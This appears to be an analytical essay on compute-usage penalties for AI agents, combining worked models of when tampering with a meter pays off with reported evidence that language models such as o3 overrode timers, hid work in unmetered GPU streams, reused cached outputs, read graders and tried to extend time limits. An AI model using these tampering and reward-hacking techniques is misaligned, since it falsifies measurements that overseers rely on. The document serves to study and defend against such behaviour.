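An agent that can predict the results of actions it has never taken could work out that tampering would raise its reward without having tried it. People can see how altering the reward process would do this, and Everitt and colleagues see no reason in principle why a capable learning system couldn't see it too. A language model's training text already covers system clocks, log files and how to edit them. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 snapshots searched for or opened the grader in up to a third of samples. In one transcript, which the researchers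 picked as an illustration, a model added irrelevant text-processing to its code because a hidden grading file checked for it. Reading a grader is very different from altering a clock, but these results suggest that we shouldn't rely on models being unaware that they could tamper if they can explore their own machines.

### The cost of deciding

The diagram so far has a flaw that matters more for compute meters than for cameras. It shows the agent's decision as a single square, as if choosing the best action took no time or power. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's predictive model, which forecasts the results of its actions, affects the environment only through those actions. This assumption is harmless for most questions about tampering, but a metered agent violates it whenever it thinks, because running the predictive model advances the clock. The 2019 paper acknowledges that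 bounded rationality, meaning the limits on how well an agent can reason, doesn't show up prominently in this kind of analysis.

The arrow from action to true use is right for the computing that the agent orders, but wrong for the computing that it does in order to choose. Suppose the agent thinks for 10 seconds, then decides to run a program, which runs for 30. The action causes the 30 seconds of computing, but it can't cause the 10 seconds that were over before it began. According to the 2019 paper, there should be a directed path from one node to another only if an outside intervention on the first could change the second. If an engineer substituted a different program at the last moment, that could change the 30 seconds but not the 10. A penalty meant to produce mild optimization is aimed mainly at the computing that the agent does in order to choose, which is where the diagram is wrong.

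A better diagram has a node for deliberation, placed before the action:

deliberation → true use → reading → penalty

deliberation → action → meter state → reading → penalty

Deliberation also improves task value by changing which action the agent picks. Modellers often leave out nodes for simplicity, but Everitt and colleagues warn in the 2019 paper that a model must include any node that explains why two others vary together. Deliberation is such a node, because longer thinking affects the action and also raises true compute use.

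The new node would have to represent both how long the agent thinks and which options it examines, since tampering may or may not be among them. Searching for a way to alter the clock takes computation, which is penalized while the meter is intact, so the penalty somewhat discourages the agent from looking for ways around it. The effect is weak if the agent expects to be able to reset the counter to zero, since that would also erase the penalty for the search.

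The node may also need a direct arrow to meter state. Heavy computing heats a chip, and heat can shift the calibration of a sensor on the same board. An agent could then disturb its meter just by computing in a certain pattern, without taking any action that a monitor could block.

It is less clear whether the node should be a square or a circle. If it is a square, the agent decides how much to think. But that decision also takes thinking, which requires another node before it, and so on in an endless regress. A modeller can stop the regress with a fixed rule, such as a brief check every second on whether to continue, and treat the compute used by the check as a constant. If the node is a circle, deliberation is a habit that training has given the agent. This avoids the regress, but the agent can no longer choose to think less, so the penalty works only through the training that formed the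 habit.

A language model that writes out its reasoning may be better drawn as a chain of small squares. Each square is a decision to write a particular fragment of text or to stop, and each decision takes a roughly predictable amount of computing. Every square would have its own arrow to true use, and at any of them the model could start tampering with the meter instead of working on the task.

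## How much tampering is worth, and whether the penalty deters it

An agent that chooses its actions for reward has reason to tamper only if the reward it gains by tampering exceeds the reward it loses. The gain depends on the task and on λ, and raising λ changes both the gain and the loss. The example below uses an invented task to show how large these effects can be.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent that spends c units of computation on a task produces work worth

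V(c) = 100(1 − e^(−c/10))

points. Early units of computation are worth the most. Ten units produce work worth 63 points, twenty produce 86 and thirty produce 95, and more computing brings the value ever closer to 100. Let λ lie between 0 and 10 points per unit. While the meter is intact, the reading equals c, so the agent's reward is V(c) − λc.

The agent does best to continue until another unit would add less value than it costs. After c units, further computing adds value at a rate of 10e^(−c/10) points per unit. Setting this equal to λ gives the best stopping point for an honest agent:

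c* = 10 ln(10/λ)

At that point the work is worth 100 − 10λ points, and the agent's net reward is 100 − 10λ − λc*. With λ = 2, the agent uses 16.1 units, produces work worth 80 points, loses 32.2 points to the penalty and keeps 47.8.

Now suppose the agent can set the reading to zero and keep it there. Computation no longer costs it anything, so it can go on computing and get as close to 100 points as it likes. Before the cost of tampering itself, it gains

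100 − (100 − 10λ − λc*) = λ(c* + 10)

points. Of this, λc* is the penalty that an honest agent pays, and 10λ is the value of the work that an honest agent leaves undone because of the penalty. With λ = 2, these come to 32.2 and 20 points.

| λ | Honest use, c* | Value of honest work | Honest net reward | Gain from tampering | Most metered units worth spending on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 90 | 67.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
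| 2 | 16.1 | 80 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 50 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 16.9 |

A stronger penalty therefore makes tampering more valuable. Suppose the agent counts the risk of getting caught as a loss of 60 points, and tampering has no other downside. At λ = 2, the agent leaves the meter alone because tampering would gain it only 52.2 points. If the designer raises λ to 5 to make the agent milder, the gain rises to 84.7 points and the agent tampers.

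The last column of the table pulls the other way. If the meter counts the computation that goes into tampering, a stronger penalty makes that computation more expensive too. Say that finding and carrying out the tampering takes s units, and that the agent still has to pay for them afterwards. Tampering then costs λs points, so it pays exactly when λs is less than λ(c* + 10), or

s < c* + 10

The limit is 26.1 units at λ = 2, which is more than the 16.1 units an honest agent would use on the entire task. At λ = 5, the limit is 16.9 units.

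The penalty therefore deters only tampering that takes a lot of metered computation. The limit stays at 10 units or more while λ is below 10. Raising λ above 10 would lower the limit further, but an honest agent would then earn the most by doing no work. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes an agent in a similar position, where the puzzles are so hard, or the penalty so high, that it might do best to give up at once.

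The limit also depends on details the designer may not know. If the tampering has only a 50 per cent chance of working, the agent should spend at most 13 units on it at λ = 2. If it is certain to work and lasts through ten such tasks, it is worth up to 261 units. If the agent can erase the charge for the s units when it resets the meter, the penalty sets no limit.

Tampering can also be partial. An agent that slows its clock to half speed at λ = 2 faces the same choice as an honest agent at λ = 1. It searches more, raising its true use from 16.1 units to 23.0, but the designer sees the reading fall to 11.5. The agent's reward rises by 19.2 points, so the change is worth up to 9.6 metered units.

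### Why a flawed penalty might partly protect itself

These calculations assume that the agent already knows it can tamper and what tampering would require. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Megan Kinniment (2022) considers an agent that still has to discover the option. She argues that a penalty on thinking makes an agent search less, and so makes it less likely to find a way around the penalty. If so, even a badly specified penalty offers some protection against being circumvented.

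She explains the effect of the penalty with an imaginary ticket machine. Each ticket has a fixed price and carries a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The player can buy as many tickets as they like but can cash in only the best one, for a payoff equal to its number. If tickets were free, the player should always buy another. If each cost more than 0.5, the player shouldn't buy even one, because the average ticket is worth 0.5.

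For prices in between, the player compares the price of another ticket with what it is likely to add. If the best ticket so far is b, the next one beats it with probability 1 − b, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − b)/2 on average. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − b)²/2. The player should stop when this is less than the price, which happens when

b > 1 − √(2 × cost)

At a price of 0.02 per ticket, the player stops at the first ticket above 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. At 0.00005, the player holds out for a ticket above 0.99, which takes 100 on average.

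*Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on the mathematics of when to stop, proves the same rule for a house seller who pays a fixed cost for each offer, whether or not the seller can go back to an earlier one. The bar also equals the seller's expected earnings after costs. For the ticket player, at a price of 0.02, the winning ticket is worth 0.9 on average and the five tickets cost 0.1, which leaves 0.8, equal to the bar.

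In Kinniment's analogy, each ticket represents a plan, and its price represents the penalty for thinking up and evaluating that plan. The agent still maximizes its total reward, but it behaves as if it were satisficing, or accepting any option above some threshold. The designer doesn't have to choose the threshold, because it follows from the search penalty.

She then supposes that at every step the agent could take an "escape" action that sends some of its computation elsewhere, where the penalty doesn't apply. The agent would probably score this action extremely highly. But on the first step it hasn't escaped yet, so it is still penalized for each plan it considers and does best to take the first one that is good enough. If the threshold for "good enough" is low and many honest plans meet it, the agent will probably act on one of those. Her example is off-meter computation, but the argument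 applies equally to slowing a clock.

Some invented numbers give an idea of the size of the protection. Suppose the agent draws its plans at random. One in 1,000 tampers with the meter, and every such plan clears the bar. The other 999 are honest, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the bar is b, the chance that the first acceptable plan tampers is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × (1 − b))

The risk is about 0.5 per cent with the bar at 0.8 and about 9 per cent with the bar at 0.99. A penalty that lowers the bar from 0.99 to 0.8 therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 18, but the agent gives up roughly a tenth of its plan's value.

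Random search of this kind closely resembles quantilization, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected value and picks at random from the top few per cent of some distribution, such as the actions a person might take. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports her bound on the expected harm. Picking from the top 10 per cent multiplies the expected harm of the original distribution by at most 10, and picking from the top 1 per cent by at most 100. In the example above, a bar of 0.8 accepts about a fifth of all plans and multiplies the original 0.1 per cent risk of tampering by about five. Raising the bar to 0.99 reduces the share accepted to about 1.1 per cent and multiplies the original risk by 91.

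The comparison also shows that both methods are safe only if bad plans are rare in the distribution to begin with. If one plan in ten tampers, a bar of 0.8 gives a 36 per cent chance of tampering. Taylor and colleagues call the choice of distribution the main problem with quantilizers, because the top 1 per cent of the distribution has to contain plans that work, while a random draw from all of it has to be safe. A compute penalty doesn't solve that problem. The distribution consists of the plans that training has made the agent likely to think of, and an agent that has tampered successfully in training may think of tampering first.

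### How the risk accumulates

Kinniment calls her arguments rough and exploratory, and she doesn't expect a straightforward version to keep actual agents mild. She also cautions that the protection has to hold at every step. If the agent escapes the penalty completely, it no longer has any reason to be mild, and it optimizes as hard as it can from the next step onwards. A constant chance of escape at each step makes eventual escape almost certain. At 1 per cent a step, the chance of at least one escape in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. At the 0.5 per cent from the random search, it is 39 per cent over 100 choices. To keep the total below 1 per cent over 100 steps, the designer would need a chance of about 1 in 10,000 at each step.

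Kinniment suggests that designers would need a very low chance of escape at each step, a limited number of steps, or some further technique to keep the agent mild. Limiting the number of steps seems easiest, for example by restoring the meter and restarting the agent after each task. But this helps only if the restart also undoes whatever the agent changed, and it wouldn't stop a program the agent had left running on another machine.

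Partial escape also makes further escape more likely, because it weakens the agent's mildness. In the random-search example, suppose the penalty is initially 0.02 for each plan examined, and the agent happens to pick a plan that slows the clock. The penalty for examining each later plan is then smaller, so the agent holds out for a better plan, examines more of them and is more likely to find another way to tamper.

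| Clock speed | Penalty per plan considered | Bar | Chance that the next chosen plan tampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.5% |
| Half | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.7% |
| One quarter | 0.005 | 0.90 | 1.0% |
| One hundredth | 0.0002 | 0.98 | 4.8% |
| One four-hundredth | 0.00005 | 0.99 | 9.1% |

The feedback is slow at first. Halving the clock's speed multiplies the risk by only about 1.4, and a designer who checks the clock between tasks might have time to notice. An agent that slowed the clock a hundredfold in one step would leave much less time. Kinniment warns that such feedback cycles could, in the worst case, cause sudden, hard-to-foresee changes in behaviour, either when a designer adjusts the penalty or when the agent changes its estimate of what an action would bring.

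The ticket machine can produce this kind of sudden change once the agent knows that tampering plans exist. So far the agent has set its bar as if every plan scored between 0 and 1. A tampering plan could be worth far more, because it might remove the penalty from many later tasks. The agent still sets the bar so that the expected improvement over it from one more plan equals the cost of considering that plan. The results below assume a cost of 0.02 per plan and one tampering plan in every 1,000.

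| Value of a tampering plan | Bar | Chance that the chosen plan tampers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 0.96 | 2.2% |
| More than 21 | Above 1 | 100% |

If the agent values tampering at more than 21 points, it turns down every honest plan, even a perfect one, and searches until it finds a way to tamper. The search takes 1,000 plans on average and uses up 20 points, which still leaves the agent with more than the 1 point a perfect honest plan would earn. Raising the agent's estimate of what tampering is worth from 20 to 22 therefore turns a 2 per cent risk of tampering into a certainty. Deducting fewer points for each plan searched lowers the threshold sharply. At 0.00005 points per plan, the agent holds out for tampering as soon as it is worth more than 1.05 points.

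### Looking for tampering on purpose

Even this agent draws its plans at random and has to wait for a tampering plan to turn up. A more capable agent can choose where to search. It might spend its first few seconds checking whether it has permission to change the clock, before considering any ordinary plans. If that takes little computation, the penalty on search barely discourages the check.

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when it is best to try a long shot first. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) describes his problem, in which an agent called Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each has a known cost to open and an unknown prize, and she can keep only the best prize she finds. Weitzman gave each box a reservation value, the size of the prize already in hand that would make her indifferent between opening the box and leaving it closed. Pandora should open boxes in descending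 order of reservation value and stop when she has a prize larger than the reservation value of every box still closed.

The box with the best average prize may not be the best one to open first. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives an example in which one box has a higher average prize, a lower cost and less variation than another, yet Pandora should open the other box first. A box with a small chance of a very large prize is attractive because, if it is empty, she can still open the ordinary box.

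Tampering can be a box of this kind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent can spend 2 points to work out an honest plan that is equally likely to be worth 40 or 60 points. It can also spend 3 points to inspect the clock, with a 10 per cent chance of finding a way to tamper worth 100 points and a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. The reservation value of the honest search is 56, because a 50 per cent chance of improving on 56 by 4 points is worth the 2 points spent on the search. By the same reasoning, the reservation value of inspecting the clock is 70. The agent should therefore inspect the clock first, although this takes more points and yields only 10 on average, compared with 50 for the honest search. Its expected net reward is then 50.2 points, against 48 if it ignores the clock.

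If inspecting the clock uses up more points, the agent leaves it until later but may still do it. At 5 points, the reservation value of inspecting falls to 50, so the agent works out an honest plan first. It stops if that plan is worth 60, but goes on to inspect the clock if the plan is worth only 40. With these numbers, the agent looks for a way to tamper only when its honest work is going badly, so a test on easy tasks could miss the behaviour.

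Kinniment's argument is therefore strongest for an agent that doesn't know where the loopholes are, and much weaker for one that knows how to change a clock. The penalty can still help deter tampering that takes long and uncertain work, such as finding an unknown flaw in a well-protected system.

### Building a maximizer to save effort

The agent might also find that the easiest plan is to have something else do the optimizing. *Mild optimization* treats this as a problem of reflective stability. A way of making decisions is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it would choose to keep it even when it could replace it. Satisficing does not meet this standard. A satisficer would accept building another satisficer, but it may just as readily accept building a maximizer, since either could meet its threshold.

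Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, goes further, arguing that a satisficer that can modify itself has a reason to become a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected value, so the satisficer can expect its goal to do at least as well after the change. If its original plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the satisficer can reach its threshold more easily by rewriting itself.

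Several readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has nothing to gain from becoming a maximizer. One of them gave an example where a satisficer would gain. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. If she became a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10 and could expect 9, which meets her threshold. Another reader pointed out that a better satisficer would choose its whole strategy in advance and wouldn't need to become a maximizer, but such an agent would also hold out for the 10.

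Armstrong's argument doesn't carry over directly to an agent with a compute penalty. That agent is already a maximizer, and it searches little only because searching reduces its reward. If it rewrote itself to ignore the penalty, it would search more, incur a larger penalty and end up with less reward. Kinniment notes that the mildness in her model doesn't depend on a special way of making decisions that the agent might want to discard, so it might be reflectively stable by default.

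This seems right for an agent whose meter covers everything it builds. If the meter doesn't cover a helper program, the agent has no reason to make that helper mild. Suppose the agent in the worked example, at λ = 2, spends 5 metered units writing a program that does the task on an unmetered machine and optimizes as hard as it can. The agent loses 10 points to the penalty and can still get close to 90 in total, compared with 47.8 for doing the work itself. By the same rule as in that example, building the helper raises the agent's score if it takes fewer than 26.1 units. The meter's reading of 5 is accurate for the first program but leaves out the helper's hard optimization.

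A reader of Kinniment's essay suggested that an agent might build an unrestrained successor, and she replied that the self-protection argument already covers this. In her view, building a successor is one more escape action, and an agent that takes the first good-enough plan may never consider it. Her reply works if building a successor is a rare and elaborate idea, but it may be an obvious one for an agent whose reward falls as it spends more effort.

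Unlike compute penalties, quantilizers have some defence against delegating to a maximizer. According to MIRI, a quantilizer will avoid delegating if doing so is bizarre under its distribution, even when delegating has the highest expected value. A compute penalty depends only on how much computation the agent uses, so a bizarre plan is penalized no more than an ordinary one that uses the same amount. A designer could perhaps penalize search and draw plans from a distribution of ordinary human actions. This combination would still be weak over many steps, since MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

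Taylor and colleagues proposed an experiment that could help settle how agents find such plans. They suggested building games like the classic Atari ones, with deliberate glitches that a clever sequence of moves could exploit, and seeing which methods score well without using the glitches. For a compute penalty, one glitch could be a move that resets the agent's own counter. Researchers could vary λ and the difficulty of the reset, and record whether agents find the reset by accident while trying ordinary moves or search for it.

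## Language models scored by timers they can reach

The closest available evidence comes from tests that score a language model on how fast it can make a program run. The timer often runs on the same machine as the model's own code. Since a lower reading earns a higher score, the model has a reason to lower the reading, as an agent with a compute penalty would. But the timer covers only the program the model submits, so the model can spend an hour looking for ways to fool the timer without adding to the reading. Unlike in the earlier worked example, the computation spent on tampering doesn't reduce the reward. These tests can therefore show whether models interfere with a meter they can reach, but not whether a penalty on thinking would stop them from looking for a way to do it.

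Most of the tests involve GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. The main program hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. To time the work correctly, it must wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock, a step called synchronisation. Otherwise, the timer records little more than the time taken to hand over the work.

### Models that only knew how they would be scored

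*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by the research organisation METR, describes several tests of this kind. METR gave models from different developers programming and AI research tasks, then looked for reward hacking, meaning attempts to get a high score by exploiting the scoring or the set-up instead of doing the task. The detailed figures are for an early version of OpenAI's o3.

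One task was to write a fast GPU program, and METR found reward hacking in 6 of 24 runs. The hacks included overwriting the grader's timer, which is meter tampering, and copying an answer the grader had already computed. METR gives a single figure for both, so it detected timer tampering in at most 25 per cent of the runs.

In one run, the released version of o3 combined the two. Its program fetched the grader's answer and switched off synchronisation, so the timer stopped without waiting for the GPU and the program appeared almost infinitely fast. Switching off synchronisation changes the meter state θ. Fetching the answer is off-meter computation, since the grader did the computing outside the timed interval and θ is unchanged. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, so ignorance of what the user wanted is unlikely to explain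 the behaviour.

In another task, o3 had to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model, while leaving the final model almost unchanged. METR found reward hacking in all 21 runs. Its example is computing the answer beforehand and storing it, so that the script seems very fast. The timer correctly measures the new script's running time, but the real work happened before the timer started. METR's most striking figure is therefore evidence of computation done off the meter rather than of models altering clocks, since a model that can skip the timed work has little to gain by slowing the timer.

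An engineer who independently reran the fine-tuning task got the same result in all ten runs of o3, as judged by another language model. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* adapted one of METR's research tasks, along with tests involving chess and shutdown, and compared five models. Across these tests, o3 hacked the most, often even when told not to, while Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hacked less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

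METR did not feed any of its scores back to the models as reward. It takes the behaviour as a sign that models learned to cheat in training and then did the same on similar tasks. If that is right, removing a compute penalty at deployment may be too late to prevent the cheating.

The rates also vary greatly with the task. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks that includes the two above, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set. METR suggests that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have drawn its attention to ways around it. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different supporting software for them. None of these percentages can be taken as o3's general tendency to tamper.

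### A model trained on the timer's reading

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster GPU programs for KernelBench, a standard set of 250 tasks, and used a timer to set the reward. The reward was the running time of a reference program divided by that of the model's program, so a program that took 5 milliseconds when the reference took 10 earned a reward of 2.

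A GPU can take its work from several queues, known as streams, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. Early in training, the model learned to create extra streams and do work there. If a program needed 10 milliseconds of computing and did 9 of them in an extra stream, the timer could read as little as 1 millisecond, making the reward ten times too high. Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 programs used extra streams this way, and they call the apparent 18-fold overall speedup entirely artificial. After they changed the timing and the training, their final system averaged a 3.12-fold speedup, with a median of 1.42.

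This was off-meter computation on a large scale. The timer worked as designed, but it didn't cover most of the GPU's queues. Programmers also use extra queues for legitimate reasons, so the model may have found the gap by accident while trying an ordinary optimization. An agent trained under a compute penalty could learn to use an unmetered processor in the same way.

Some of the programs also computed off the meter by putting off the work until the grader checked the answer, after the timer had stopped. Others shrank the problem's dimensions or returned a stored result from an earlier input. Some of those stored results were wrong but close enough to pass the correctness check. In these cases the timer correctly recorded a short running time, and the weakness was in the check, which passed programs that hadn't done the full task.

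Models rewarded for speed don't always learn to exploit the timer. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning with GPU programs, lists six types of exploit, most of which don't interfere with the timing. For example, some programs call the existing library routine and then pass its output through a custom program that only copies it, so the model gets credit for a custom program without having written a useful one. A model probably learns whichever loophole is easiest to find, which may not be the timer.

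### How many exploits alter the clock

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) presents 235 GPU programming problems from the chip maker NVIDIA and counts exploits by type. AI agents wrote programs for the problems and submitted them to a sandbox, an isolated environment for checking and timing code. The sandbox rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent, for reward hacking. The last column of the table below sorts the exploits by the definitions used for compute meters.

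| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing at lower precision | 259 | 6.4% | Exploiting the unit |
| Overriding timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Meter tampering |
| Hiding work in streams the timer doesn't record | 100 | 2.5% | Off-meter computation |
| Reusing output cached before the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% | Off-meter computation |
| Everything else | 29 | 0.7% | Mixed |

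Fewer than a quarter of the rejected submissions altered the meter, so 3.3 per cent is a better estimate of how often these agents falsified a reading than the headline figure of 14.5 per cent. Off-meter computation was somewhat more common, at about 4 per cent.

Lower precision is the largest category and the most debatable. An agent might do a calculation with 16-bit numbers, then convert the result to the 32-bit format the problem requires. The program is faster, and the timer measures its speed correctly, but the agent has exploited the fact that the timer doesn't account for precision. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision if the input and output formats match and the answer stays within a tight tolerance, so a different tolerance would have produced a different count.

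The agents' weights didn't change during these runs, but the process still selected for speed. After each round, the next group of agents could see every valid submission and build on it, so an exploit that got past the checks could have spread from one group to the next. The count is also of submissions rather than agents, so a single agent that kept resubmitting the same trick would have raised the rate. Lin and colleagues don't name the models behind the agents, so these rates can't be compared with o3's.

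Any such rate also depends on the detector. The sandbox combined checks on running programs with a language model that read the submitted code, and Lin and colleagues say that novel exploits still occasionally emerge. To test its own detection, METR inspected unusually high scores in a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and also had a language model review each run. Both methods caught the same two hacks, the language model alone caught two more, and inspecting scores alone caught one more. METR concludes that its totals may be significant underestimates.

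### Harder tasks and longer thinking

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models the same tasks, which makes it easier to compare them. The models could run commands and edit files in a sandbox, and the tasks included processing data, searching logs and making programs faster. Overall exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8 per cent. The tasks on making programs faster had the highest rates overall, with 14.5 per cent for o3 and 15.8 per cent for R1-Zero.

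Those figures cover all exploits, including reading files meant for the grader, not just interference with timers. By one count in the paper, tampering with the evaluation made up 19 per cent of exploits. In the speed tasks, only times measured by a grader outside the sandbox counted towards success, so altering a local timing script did not improve a model's official result. The paper gives an example of tampering in which a model edits such a script. The main text presents the model's reasoning excerpts as verbatim, but the appendix describes them as synthetic reconstructions, so the example is not a record of an actual run.

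Thaman's most useful result for compute meters is that all 13 models had higher exploit rates on harder tasks. He made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter time and memory budgets, but kept the opportunities for exploitation the same. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. The exploit rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from zero to 1.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, although a rise that small could be chance for any single model. This pattern resembles the earlier calculation, in which an agent inspects the clock only after its honest plan turns out badly.

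This also happens on tasks that are possible to solve. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* describes frontier models exploiting the evaluation in GSO, a set of realistic but challenging tasks that involve making code faster.

Another experiment bears on Kinniment's argument that a penalty on thinking partly protects itself. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) varied how much models reasoned before acting. For some models, the low setting was 2,480 tokens and the high setting was 16,000. The tasks didn't involve timers, but each let models score well by doing something the designers didn't want, such as logging an invalid sale to meet a quota.

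All six models exploited their tasks more often at the high reasoning setting than at the low one. This supports Kinniment's argument only weakly, because the error bars overlapped for three of the models and every model had at least one task on which more reasoning led to less exploitation. The two Claude models also exploited their tasks most often, or tied for most often, with no reasoning. A little reasoning may help a model notice that an exploit is wrong, while a lot may help it find one. If so, a strong compute penalty could remove useful reasoning along with the harmful kind. However, the experiment limited the models' reasoning from outside and did not penalize them for using it, so they had no extra motive to hide computation.

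### Instructions, training and access

METR tried to stop o3 from hacking the fine-tuning task by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. It tested each wording 20 times and recorded how often the model's first response described a plan to hack.

| Addition to the prompt | Share planning to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
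| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will support research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per wording, the drop from 80 to 70 per cent is a difference of two runs, which could easily be chance. The engineer who reran the task also got no improvement by telling o3 that it couldn't copy the reference model. But o3 hacked in only 3 of 10 runs when warned that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification. This is consistent with the model weighing the consequences of getting caught, but ten runs and a lightly tested judge are weak evidence. The hacking returned when the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, without the warning.

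Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with instructions that named the specific exploit. These lowered the exploitation rate for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales task but changed less in coding tasks where one of the tests was wrong. The researchers point out that designers of real systems wouldn't know every exploit in advance. An instruction like this for a compute meter would have to cover every place where an agent could hide work.

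Li and colleagues judged that prompting alone was not enough to deal with the extra streams, so they changed the timer to wait for every stream. They also changed the training. When the reward jumped, a second model checked the program for exploits, using the three most similar known cases as a guide. They also capped each reward at 1.5 standard deviations from the average. The cap reduces what an exploit can gain, but an exploit that gets past the second model still receives as much reward as the best legitimate program. Their description of these measures doesn't give exploit rates with and without each one, so it is hard to tell how much the training changes helped beyond repairing the timer.

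Training can also make the problem worse. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, had an exploit rate of 0.6 per cent, while R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement, had a rate of 13.9 per cent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models and found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised exploit rates by 32 to 170 per cent. The models in a pair can differ in more than one way, so neither comparison fully isolates the cause. METR also warns that penalising the hacks a monitor catches may teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect.

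Limiting access had a clearer effect. When Thaman restricted which files the agents could read, protected the evaluation files and added checks on intermediate work, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while task success stayed at about 83 per cent. Newer benchmarks for GPU programs apply the same idea to timing. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timer in a separate process, and *CANN Bench* (2026) keeps the measurement path under the evaluator's control.

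### Limits on a system's own running time

An older case more closely resembles a meter on the agent's own use. In August 2024, Sakana AI described the AI Scientist, a system that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. When some experiments exceeded the developers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code run faster.

The limit applied to computation that the system itself had ordered, which the timers in the GPU tests did not measure. But extending a limit changes what happens at a given reading and leaves the reading itself correct, so it is closer to lowering λ than to slowing the clock. The system also faced only a cut-off, with no penalty for each second, so it had nothing to gain from a lower reading as long as its experiments finished in time.

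Thaman reports that o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero similarly tried to change a task's constraints so they could succeed, especially on the hard versions. Those versions had tighter time and memory budgets, but he doesn't specify which constraints the models tried to change.

In none of these cases did a model falsify a penalty on its own computation. The tests could not have revealed this, because none of them reduced a model's reward according to how much computation it used. The closest example of a false reading of an agent's own working time involves human programmers, whom METR hired to do its tasks for comparison and gave a financial incentive to score well. On rare occasions, one of them failed to start the clock on time.

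## Agents that judge the future by their present objective

An alternative to guarding the penalty rule is to change how the agent scores its plans, so that it gains nothing by rewriting the rule. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that defines their goal. Schmidhuber had the program judge each rewrite by the goal it has beforehand. A program whose goal is to win at chess would then reject a rewrite that rewards it for losing, because it would win fewer games afterwards. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches the same conclusion for a different kind of agent, one that can change its own goal or how heavily it discounts the future.

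A current-objective agent scores predicted futures with the reward function it has now. Researchers call this design current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function.

### How the agent scores a plan

At each time k, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It looks up the reward rule in force, including the penalty weight λ.
2. For each plan it is considering, it predicts the states that would follow.
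3. It scores every predicted state with the rule from step 1, even if the plan would change that rule.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with whatever rule is in force by then.

An ordinary reward-maximizing agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

where the sum runs over all later times t, S_t is the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t is the reward rule in force at that time. Θ_t includes λ but not the meter state θ. A current-objective agent maximizes

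Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

instead. Only a subscript has changed, but the agent no longer earns anything by editing the rule. An edit made now affects the rule from the next step onwards, and none of those later rules appears in the sum. Θ_k does appear, but it was in force before the agent chose its action, so the agent can't change it.

The method needs an agent that predicts states and then scores them. A language model trained only on its final score has no separate prediction step for a designer to modify, so the method doesn't apply directly to models like o3.

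### When the rule is going to change

The rule can still change between steps, perhaps because a designer corrects it. The agent then follows the new rule and may undo its earlier work. Everitt and colleagues describe two kinds of current-objective agent that deal with this differently. One kind, here called change-aware, predicts that it will later follow the new rule, and scores that behaviour by the present rule. The other, here called change-ignoring, plans as if it would always follow the present rule.

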